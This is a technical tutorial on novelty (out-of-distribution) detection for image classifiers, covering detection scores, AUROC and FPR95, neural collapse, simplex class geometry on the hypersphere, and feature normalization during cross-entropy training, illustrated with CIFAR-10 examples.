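# Training Compact Hyperspherical Class Clusters for Novelty Detection

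## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's features

Novelty detection means deciding whether an input belongs to any of the classes a classifier learned in training. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. A novelty detector adds a score and rejects inputs whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Most detectors compute this score from quantities the classifier already produces, so their success depends on how training has arranged those quantities. One family of training methods controls this arrangement by packing the examples of each class into a tight cluster on the surface of a sphere and pushing the clusters apart. This is meant to leave gaps where unfamiliar inputs will land.

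CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, is a convenient running example. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on it will assign a photograph of a fox to one of these classes, perhaps dog, and will also assign a photograph of a house number to one of them. Both photographs are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, also called novel inputs, because their true labels lie outside the ten classes. A new photograph of a dog is in-distribution (ID), even if it is blurred, because "dog" is still the correct label.

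Novel inputs that resemble the training classes, such as a fox shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, are harder to detect than those that plainly differ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about forty detection methods, calls the first kind near-OOD and the second far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, including foxes. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same pool of images, so a detector gets little help from differences in style and has to rely on content. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that resemblance is hard to judge, so the benchmark groups its novel datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors.

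The terms for this task overlap. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "novelty detection" only for deciding whether an input is unfamiliar. Open-set recognition also requires the system to name the right class for the inputs it accepts. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually requires this too, and differs mainly in how researchers build the test. Open-set researchers tend to train on some classes of a dataset and treat the rest as unknown, while OOD researchers tend to take unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. The CIFAR-10 detector must both reject unfamiliar inputs and classify familiar ones, since rejecting foxes is of little use if it stops recognizing dogs.

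### From image to probability

A network passes an image $x$ through many layers. The output of the last layer before the classification layer is the feature, or embedding, a vector $h(x)$ with 512 entries in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in CIFAR-10 experiments. The classification layer has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$, and turns the feature into one number per class, the logit:

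$$\ell_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c = \|w_c\|\,\|h(x)\|\cos\theta_c + b_c,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the feature and the weight vector. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j(x)/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 in ordinary training; a lower value makes the probabilities more extreme.

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is the negative log of the probability given to the correct class $y$. At $T=1$ it equals $-\ell_y + \log\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. Gradient descent raises the correct logit in proportion to $1-p(y \mid x)$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. Since softmax never outputs exactly 1, the loss never reaches zero, and training keeps widening the gap between logits even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

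The network can widen the gap between the correct class's logit and the others by turning the feature toward that class's weight vector or by making the feature longer. If the logits are 2, 1 and 1 and the biases are zero, doubling the feature's length gives logits of 4, 2 and 2, and the top probability rises from 0.58 to 0.79 although the direction has not changed. No term in the loss concerns images from outside the ten classes, so the position of the feature for a fox image, for example, is a by-product of training on those classes.

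### Scores from the output

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p(c \mid x),$$

which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. As a statement of confidence it is poor. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. As a way to rank inputs it did much better, because most real digits received a higher probability still. A detector needs only the ranking.

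The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the same logits differently:

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c(x)/T}.$$

Lower energy indicates a more familiar input, so detectors usually use $-E(x)$ as the score. This score can separate images that have the same top softmax probability. Suppose one image has logits 10, 4 and 4, and another has logits 6, 0 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives both images a top probability of 0.995, but their negative energies are about 10.0 and 6.0. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair from a CIFAR-10 network. A familiar image and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

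The lower energy of familiar images is a useful regularity of trained networks, but the cross-entropy loss does not enforce it, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy without changing the loss. This weakens the explanation that cross-entropy pushes down the energy of training images. Energy can also reflect patterns that have little to do with the input. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get systematically larger logits on familiar data, and subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

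### Scores from distances between features

Other detectors skip the logits and ask how far a feature lies from those of the training images. Many of them first apply L2 normalization, which divides the feature by its length, $z = h/\|h\|$, and so keeps only its direction. The results lie on the unit hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. In two dimensions this is a circle and in three the surface of a ball. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$, the cosine is just the dot product, and

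$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

The distance is therefore 1 at 60 degrees, about 1.41 at 90 degrees and 2 at 180 degrees. Ranking neighbors by distance, cosine or angle gives the same order.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, build their score on this sphere. They store the normalized feature of every training image, find the $k$-th closest to the new one, $z_{(k)}$, and take the negative distance:

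$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\|z - z_{(k)}\|.$$

For CIFAR-10 they use $k=50$. A dog should have fifty training images close by; a fox, with luck, will not.

The Mahalanobis score replaces the stored images with a summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread of features around their own class means and which all classes share. The score is

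$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c\, -\left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\left(h(x)-\mu_c\right).$$

The inverse covariance gives a deviation more weight in directions where familiar features vary less.

Lee and colleagues describe each class by a mean and a shared covariance. They justify this with the known result that if each class followed a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities would have the softmax form. The converse doesn't hold, because a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not Gaussian. Sun and colleagues tested their features for normality and rejected it for every class. If the dogs formed two clumps, say close-ups and distant shots, their mean would fall in the empty space between them, and a fox that landed there would match the dog class perfectly. Using nearest neighbors avoids this problem but requires storing 50,000 vectors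 instead of ten means and a matrix.

All four scores are post-hoc, meaning they can be computed from a trained network without changing its training. However, some methods for building spherical clusters train the network without a classification layer. Such a network has no logits, so only the two distance scores apply to it directly.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten inputs

Suppose a detector gives five CIFAR-10 test images the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, where higher means more familiar. Two images of foxes get 0.85 and 0.50, and three images of house numbers get 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

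AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random novel one. Here the detector correctly orders 21 of the 25 pairs of a familiar and a novel input, so its AUROC is 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

FPR95 is the share of novel inputs accepted at the strictest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of familiar inputs. With only five familiar images, the threshold must accept all five, which puts it at 0.40. Both foxes pass and no house number does, so the FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Taken separately, the foxes have an AUROC of 0.60 and an FPR95 of 100%, while the house numbers have a perfect AUROC of 1.0 and an FPR95 of 0%. The pooled figures therefore depend mostly on how many foxes the tester included.

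FPR95 has a second definition, which treats novel inputs as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues use it, as does the documentation example for *FPRx* in the software library TorchUncertainty. Under this definition, the threshold must detect 95% of novel inputs, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected. On the ten inputs above, this gives 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both definitions, but FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same one.

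The two metrics can rank methods differently, since FPR95 is measured at a single threshold and AUROC averages over all of them. On house numbers, Liu and colleagues cut FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% by replacing the softmax score with an energy score, but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%.

### Neural collapse

Distance scores work best when familiar features sit in tight, well-separated clusters. Ordinary cross-entropy training already moves in that direction. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and kept going well after the training error had vanished. They found four tendencies in the final features:

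1. NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class shrink toward their class mean.
2. NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF): after subtraction of the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, as wide as possible.
3. NC3, self-duality: the weight vectors of the classification layer line up with the centered class means, up to a common scale.
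4. NC4, nearest class center: the network's decision comes to agree with the rule "pick the class whose mean is closest."

"NC1" is also the name of the number that measures the first tendency. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of features around their class means and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. With $C$ classes,

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

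where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse. An ordinary inverse does not exist here, because ten class means span at most nine of the 512 dimensions. In one dimension the formula is easy to follow. Two classes with means at $-1$ and $+1$ and a variance of 0.04 within each give $0.04/1/2 = 0.02$. Halve the spread within the classes and NC1 drops to 0.005. Multiply every feature by ten and it does not move, so a network cannot lower it merely by shrinking everything. (Neural collapse is unrelated to "model collapse," the failure of generative models caught in a loop of their own output; *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sets the two apart.)

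*Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) offers some evidence that neural collapse helps detect unfamiliar images. Liu and Qin tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10, measuring the cosine between each centered feature and the weight vector of the predicted class. Familiar images scored higher on average than house numbers, and the difference appeared long before full collapse. Their explanation is that training never pulls the features of novel images toward the weight vectors. But training doesn't push those features away either, and all four properties of collapse describe training images. The fox is harder to detect than a house number because it shares fur, ears and a snout with the dogs.

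Neural collapse weakens on new images, even those from familiar classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18's features on CIFAR-10 do not collapse on test data, and that in several settings stronger collapse on the training set was accompanied by worse test performance. A low NC1 on training images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work.

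### The steps of the task

Someone who wants more than cross-entropy delivers by accident has six things to do, and the early choices constrain the later ones.

1. Choose a target geometry. This means deciding where on the hypersphere each class should sit, how close its features should lie to its prototype (a unit vector that stands for the class), and how far apart the prototypes should be. The first distance is compactness, the second dispersion.
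2. Choose a loss whose minimum has roughly that geometry.
3. Train the network, and watch classification accuracy as well as the clusters.
4. Choose a score that can use the result. A distance score suits spherical clusters; energy partly depends on the feature length that normalization removes.
5. Test on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs separately. AUROC needs no threshold, so this can come before the last step.
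6. Set the threshold from familiar data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a simple recipe for the nearest-neighbor score: compute the distance from each training feature to its $k$-th neighbor, sort the distances, and cut at the error rate you can accept. With 50,000 images and a 5% rate, the threshold is the 47,500th distance. If new dogs cluster less tightly than the training dogs did, the detector will reject more than 5% of them, and familiar images held out from training give a safer estimate.

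## The arrangement of classes to aim for

Much of the theory about how features should sit on a hypersphere comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing inputs with one another. In its unlabeled form, the network sees two random alterations of one photograph, such as two crops, as a positive pair, and other photographs serve as negatives. If $f(x)$ is the normalized feature, the loss for a positive pair $(x,y)$ with $M$ negatives $x_i^-$ is

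$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/T}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/T}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x_i^-)\cdot f(y)/T}}.$$

This is cross-entropy with photographs in place of classes: the network has to pick the matching photograph out of $M+1$.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that this loss combines two aims, and gave each a loss of its own:

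$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2}.$$

The alignment loss averages over positive pairs and is zero when both versions of every photograph have the same feature. Wang and Isola also allow powers other than 2. The uniformity loss averages over pairs of independent photographs $x$ and $x'$. With $t=2$, two coinciding features contribute 1 to the average, two features at 90 degrees contribute 0.018, and two opposite features contribute 0.0003. Close pairs dominate the average, so lowering the loss means spreading out crowded features. The uniform distribution over the sphere is the only minimizer. The average dot product would be a simpler measure, but it can't replace this loss because it is zero both for a uniform spread and when half of the features sit at the north pole and half at the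 south pole.

Their main theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many negatives. After subtraction of $\log M$, the contrastive loss approaches

$$-\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/T}\Big].$$

Perfect alignment minimizes the left term, and perfect uniformity minimizes the right term if the network can achieve it. The approximation error shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{M}$. With a finite dataset, no network can have both properties, because perfect alignment maps each photograph to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere.

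To test whether the two properties matter, Wang and Isola trained 306 networks on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with different weights on the three losses, and fitted a linear classifier to each network's features. Networks that scored well on both properties classified best. The best network trained only on alignment and uniformity reached 81.2% accuracy, against 80.5% for the best one trained only on the contrastive loss. Continuing to train a mediocre network on one of the two losses made it worse, while training on both improved it. The pattern also held for estimating depth in indoor scenes, but it was weaker for sentences. In classifying film reviews, training on the contrastive loss gave 77.5% accuracy, against 73.8% for training on alignment and uniformity.

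All of these experiments measure how useful features are for familiar data, and none involves novel inputs. Uniformity over individual images would be a strange target for a detector anyway, because if familiar features covered the whole sphere, no region would be left for a novel input such as the fox.

### What labels change

When labels define the positive pairs, any two dog images form a positive pair. Perfect alignment then requires all 5,000 dog images in the CIFAR-10 training set to have the same feature vector, so the ten classes shrink to ten points. Uniformity then means spacing those ten points evenly. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu et al., 2022) describes the two targets as incompatible because the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) reaches its minimum when each class collapses to a point, while a uniform spread can put images from different classes side by side.

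*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) analyzes SupCon, a loss that pulls together examples of the same class in a batch and pushes other classes away. The paper proves that SupCon reaches its minimum if and only if each class has collapsed to a point and the points form a regular simplex centered on the origin, which is the simplex ETF of neural collapse. Cross-entropy has the same minimizer when the features have bounded length and the weights are bounded or penalized. The weight vectors then point at the corners of the simplex too.

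The simplex minimizes the SupCon loss summed over all possible batches. It isn't the best arrangement for every individual batch, because the best arrangement for a batch depends on which classes are in it. The proofs assume that every class has the same number of examples, that the number of classes is at most one more than the number of feature dimensions, and that the encoder is powerful enough to place every training image wherever the loss is lowest.

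Real networks come reasonably close to the simplex. Graf and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and with SupCon. Both losses share this target, but SupCon gave tighter classes, class means nearer to the simplex, and better test accuracy. With cross-entropy, the weight vectors reached the simplex on average, but the features were somewhat further from it.

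### The angle between classes

The angle in the simplex follows from one inequality. Let $p_1,\dots,p_C$ be unit vectors, one per class. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_c p_c\Big\|^2 = C + \sum_{i\ne j} p_i\cdot p_j.$$

The last sum has $C(C-1)$ terms, so the average cosine between two classes is at least $-1/(C-1)$. The largest cosine cannot be below the average. Hence no arrangement can push its closest pair of classes further apart than

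$$\theta_C = \arccos\!\left(-\frac{1}{C-1}\right),$$

and an arrangement reaches this value only if the vectors sum to zero and all pairs have the same angle.

We can build such an arrangement from $C$ perpendicular unit vectors by subtracting their mean from each and rescaling the results to length 1. This is the standard simplex ETF, which Papyan and colleagues write as $\sqrt{C/(C-1)}\,(I-\tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top)$. It spans $C-1$ dimensions.

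| Classes | Cosine between class means | Angle between class means | Angle from the midpoint to each mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.500 | 120° | 60° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 48.2° |
| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° | 45.3° |

With many classes, the ideal angle between class means is barely wider than a right angle, so it matters little that standard networks can't exceed 90 degrees. A ResNet's last block ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so all entries of a feature are at least zero and two features can never be more than 90 degrees apart. Graf and colleagues saw the resulting shortfall on CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes it was too small to notice. Subtracting the overall mean before measuring angles also removes the shortfall, since it turns ten perpendicular means of equal length into an exact simplex. The same network can therefore have 90 degrees between raw class means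 and 96.4 between centered ones, so a reported angle means little unless one knows whether the means were centered.

A simplex for ImageNet's thousand classes needs at least 999 dimensions, but ResNet-18's features have only 512. When there are too few dimensions for a simplex, the bounds of Graf and colleagues still hold, but no arrangement attains them, and the best arrangement is much harder to find.

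### Where a novel input would have to land

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has reached the ideal, and a fox's feature falls midway between the dog and cat means. It then lies at half their angle from each, or 48.2 degrees, a distance of 0.82 on the unit sphere. A feature midway between $m$ of the $C$ means makes an angle with each of them whose cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C-m}{m\,(C-1)}},$$

which for ten classes gives 59.4 degrees between three means and 70.5 degrees between five. A feature orthogonal to every mean lies at 90 degrees from all of them.

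No input's feature can be more than 90 degrees from every class mean. Because the ten means sum to zero, the cosines between any feature and the means also sum to zero, so at least one of them is zero or positive. The means span only nine of the 512 dimensions, so any feature that lies in the other 503 is exactly 90 degrees from all ten.

Whether the detector rejects the fox depends on how wide the clusters are. If 95% of new dogs lie within 20 degrees of the dog mean and the threshold is set there, the detector easily rejects a fox at 48.2 degrees. If the dogs spread out to 50 degrees and the threshold moves with them, it accepts the same fox as a dog. Once the classes are roughly perpendicular, most of the possible gain comes from compactness rather than dispersion. Moving the class means from 90 degrees apart to the ideal 96.4 moves the midpoint only 3.2 degrees further from each.

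### The gap in the argument

The fox's position between the clusters was an assumption, and neither loss enforces it, because neither involves novel images. If a trained network were altered to send every photograph of a fox to the dog mean and treat all other images as before, the training loss would not change and the simplex would still be perfect. The theorem's powerful encoder makes this problem worse, because a network that can put any image anywhere doesn't have to put similar images in similar places.

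Any detection method must assume something about novel inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and novel inputs can overlap, and suggests that methods may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties. For spherical clusters to work, the way an image differs from the training images must be related to where its feature lies on the sphere.

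One way to supply that link is to make the network roughly preserve distances. For some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, and a distance $d$ between inputs, this requires

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| \le L_2\, d(x,x').$$

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the upper bound keeps features from reacting strongly to meaningless changes such as pixel noise, and the lower bound keeps different inputs from having the same feature vector. So if a fox differs enough from every dog, its feature vector cannot coincide with a dog's.

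van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, compared networks with and without this constraint. Each network fed a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose confidence falls with distance from the training data. One unconstrained version classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but had an AUROC of 0.498 against house numbers, no better than guessing. With the constraint, the AUROC was 0.959. The constrained version also used a different type of network, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit. Still, the unconstrained result is striking because house numbers are far-OOD: looking nothing like the training classes did not keep them away from the training features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this failure feature collapse. It is different from neural collapse, which concerns only training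 images.

However, distance preservation partly conflicts with the simplex. The lower bound applies to two different dogs as much as to a dog and a fox, so a network that satisfies it cannot collapse its classes completely. The bound also needs a meaningful $d$. With pixel-by-pixel distance, a dog on grass may be closer to a fox on grass than to another dog on a sofa.

In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) instead assume a link based on similarity. They treat the training images as a graph with stronger connections between more similar images, and derive the features from it. A novel image gets the feature whose dot products with the training features best reproduce its similarities to the training images. Under this assumption, a fox that resembled dogs and cats equally would land between them, and an image that resembled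 none of the training images would end up near the origin. An ordinary network does not compute features for new images this way, so the theory describes an idealized case.

In the same work, Du and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to separate familiar features from novel ones. Labels raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0% for the similar images of CIFAR-10, and from 99.96% to 99.97% for house numbers. This classifier was trained on examples of the novel data, which a real detector would not have. When they trained it on a separate collection of random images instead, labels raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC by 12.3 points, but only to 67.7%.

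### Orthogonal on average

In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tracked the mean feature of each of two novel datasets, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. As training went on, these means became nearly orthogonal to the ten class means. Their detector, also called NECO, therefore projects a feature onto the main directions of the familiar data and divides the length of the projection by the length of the whole feature, so a feature orthogonal to those directions scores zero.

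The finding concerns the average of many novel features, and individual features can be far from that average. Suppose novel images landed in equal numbers almost exactly on each of the ten class means, all shifted slightly in one common direction orthogonal to the simplex. The class means would cancel, so the average would be orthogonal to every class even though each novel image lay inside a cluster. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers the mean and not each input. With ResNet-18, NECO's AUROC was 95.9% for house numbers but 86.6% for CIFAR-100, so many individual CIFAR-100 images were evidently not where the average was.

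Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, study networks that learn one set of classes after another. They found that classes the network had stopped seeing, or had not yet seen, had means nearly orthogonal to the current ones. They define novel classes by this orthogonality and ask how further training affects them. Once the classifier's weights line up with the current class means, training updates act only in the directions those means span. Anything orthogonal to those directions changes only through weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks the weights a little at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the mean of a novel class shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. At the typical values $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, it halves in about 69,000 steps.

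In the long run, the mean novel feature therefore approaches the origin, although individual features still vary by an amount that depends on the size of the familiar class means. A score that uses feature length could exploit this. L2 normalization removes length, so a normalized feature's position depends only on its direction.

### When novel inputs fall inside a cluster

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example of the opposite outcome. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. Fur and legs are enough to separate a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both. Arranging the three class means in a perfect simplex, 120 degrees apart, would not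 help if the dogs' features landed on the cat mean.

This can happen in large networks too. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on their features for both familiar and novel inputs. Even after training on novel examples, the classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder novel datasets. The most useful feature directions also depended on the dataset. Keeping only the directions that best exposed a given novel dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on it by more than 10 points on average, but made detection worse on others. Choosing the directions in advance therefore requires knowing what the novel inputs will be.

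*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a general reason. A network that keeps only the information it needs to predict the label discards whatever all the training images have in common. If it is trained only on photographs, it does not need to record that they are photographs, so it may fail to distinguish a drawing of a cat from the training images. The proof assumes that the network discards all information unrelated to the label, which may not happen in practice, but the paper argues that discarding some of it is enough to make detection unreliable.

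A ten-class CIFAR-10 network must distinguish cats from dogs, so it has to keep features that the three-class network could discard. Those features may also separate foxes from dogs, but that is partly luck. Spherical clusters therefore help only when the network has kept some feature that sets the novel input apart, because they cannot restore one that it has discarded.

### What full collapse discards

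Full collapse also removes the differences between familiar images of the same class. If every dog has the same feature, a classifier using those features cannot tell a husky from a pug. Chen and colleagues proved a version of this for features learned from broad classes and then used to separate their subclasses. With enough data, a network collapsed by SupCon reaches the highest possible error under their criterion, which requires a clear preference for the right subclass.

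Collapse on the training images does not guarantee collapse on new ones. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied a simple model with two classes, say dogs and cats, each containing fluffy and non-fluffy animals. They proved that some solutions that minimize the SupCon loss still separate fluffy from non-fluffy animals in new data. The solution with the smallest weights does not separate them, and gradient descent tends toward simple solutions of that kind. In their simulation, the four groups were well separated at epoch 45, but the two groups within each class later merged.

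The distinctions lost in full collapse may be the ones a novelty detector needs. Snout shape, which separates a husky from a pug, could also separate a fox from both. If no boundary between the ten classes depends on snout shape, a network trained to full collapse may discard it.

Chen and colleagues tried to keep such differences by adding a term that pushes images of the same class apart. Only a small range of weights on this term gave clusters with some internal structure. Lower weights left the classes collapsed, and higher weights broke them up into a uniform spread. Even in that range, the structure could be meaningless, because swapping the positions of any two dog images leaves the loss unchanged. Two arrangements with spread differed by 35.4 points in how well they separated subclasses. To place similar dogs near each other, they also used altered copies of each image, or features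 from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. Their full method beat SupCon at separating subclasses by an average of 11.1 points on five datasets.

For novelty detection, it is therefore reasonable to aim for nearly perpendicular class means, with each cluster well within the 45 to 48 degrees that separate its mean from the midpoints between classes, but not shrunk to a point. The theory does not determine how wide the clusters should be, and in some experiments tightening them too far made detection worse.

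## Normalizing features during cross-entropy training

The smallest change that puts a classifier's features on the hypersphere is to normalize them just before the classification layer. The classification layer then computes the logits from $z = h/\|h\|$ instead of the raw feature $h$:

$$\ell_c(x) = s\, w_c\cdot z + b_c.$$

The training loss is still cross-entropy. The scale $s$ is fixed and acts as an inverse temperature, $s = 1/T$. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2024) includes code that makes the change in two lines, one to normalize the feature and one to store its original length.

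Face recognition researchers normalized features during training before novelty detection researchers did. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa, 2017) observed that a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy lowers its loss by lengthening the features of easy faces while neglecting the hard ones. When all features have the same length, the network has to turn each feature toward its class's weight vector instead, which also tightens the cluster.

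### Why unit vectors need a scale

Suppose the weight vectors have length 1 too and there are no biases. Every logit is then $s$ times a cosine. In the best possible arrangement, the simplex, each feature has a cosine of 1 with its own class and $-1/(C-1)$ with every other, so the loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+(C-1)\,e^{-sC/(C-1)}\right).$$

For ten classes and $s=1$ this is 1.38, and the correct class gets a probability of only 0.25. Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit up in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push is still 0.75 for a perfectly placed dog image, compared with 0.9 for one the network cannot tell from any other class. Training stalls because well-placed images get almost as strong a push as poorly placed ones. With $s=10$, the perfectly placed dog image gets a probability of 0.9999 and the push almost disappears.

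A very large scale causes the opposite problem. At $s=100$, a dog whose cosine with its own class is only 0.1 higher than with the other classes gets a probability of 0.9996, so the loss does little to tighten the cluster further.

*NormFace*, a 2017 paper on face verification by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, pointed out that training on normalized features is difficult even though normalization is differentiable, and proposed a softmax loss on cosines. Haas and colleagues normalize only the features. The classification weights can still grow, and their length sets the scale, so it doesn't have to be chosen by hand. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024), in *T2FNorm*, also leave the weights free but set the temperature $T$ to 0.1. Their results were good for temperatures from 0.05 to 1 and much worse above 1 or around 0.01 and below.

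### Why feature length drifts

Normalization changes the gradient as well as the logits. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the normalized feature $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the raw feature is

$$\nabla_h L = \frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(I - zz^\top\right) g.$$

The matrix $I - zz^\top$ removes the part of $g$ that points along $z$. Since $h$ is a multiple of $z$,

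$$h\cdot\nabla_h L = z^\top\left(I - zz^\top\right)g = z^\top g - (z^\top z)(z^\top g) = 0.$$

The gradient is orthogonal to the feature. This makes sense because lengthening $h$ leaves $z$ unchanged, and so leaves the loss unchanged. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore moves $h$ at a right angle to itself, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|h - \eta\nabla_h L\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla_h L\|^2.$$

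Every step makes the feature slightly longer. A feature of length 1 that moves 0.1 perpendicular to its direction then has length 1.005. The next forward pass discards the extra length but keeps the change of direction.

The factor $1/\|h\|$ gives short features larger gradients. Doubling a feature's length halves its gradient. The same sideways movement also turns a longer vector less, so the change in angle falls to a quarter. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) notes that this directs training toward poor-quality face images, which usually have short features. It also warns that a very short feature can make the gradient explode.

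The derivation treats each feature as a vector that training can move freely. In a real network, gradient descent changes weights that all images share, so an update for one dog image also moves the features of other dog images. To test whether the pattern still holds, Haas and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by their final feature length and measured how far the features had moved from epoch to epoch. The longest features had moved the most, while networks trained without normalization showed no such relationship.

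However, features don't always get longer. Regmi and colleagues found an average feature length of 6.16 for CIFAR-10 images after ordinary cross-entropy training and 0.90 after training with normalization. Weight decay may explain the difference between the two papers. It shrinks the weights that produce the features, and a loss that doesn't depend on feature length doesn't counteract the shrinking.

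### Faster collapse

Haas, Yolland and Rabus first studied normalization in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They started from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a benchmark method that fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and scores an image by the probability density at its feature. They added normalization in both training and testing, and trained ResNet-18 for 60 epochs instead of the benchmark's 350. The table gives average AUROC and accuracy in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

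| | 350 epochs, not normalized | 60 epochs, not normalized | 60 epochs, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.5 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 89.4 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| Accuracy | 93.5 | 89.8 | 92.7 |

At 60 epochs, normalization improved every measure. Compared with the full 350 epochs, detection improved slightly and accuracy was slightly lower, so the main benefit was shorter training. The larger ResNet-50, trained for 100 epochs with normalization, scored higher than its 350-epoch baseline on CIFAR-100 (89.4% against 87.1%) but lower on house numbers (94.5% against 95.5%).

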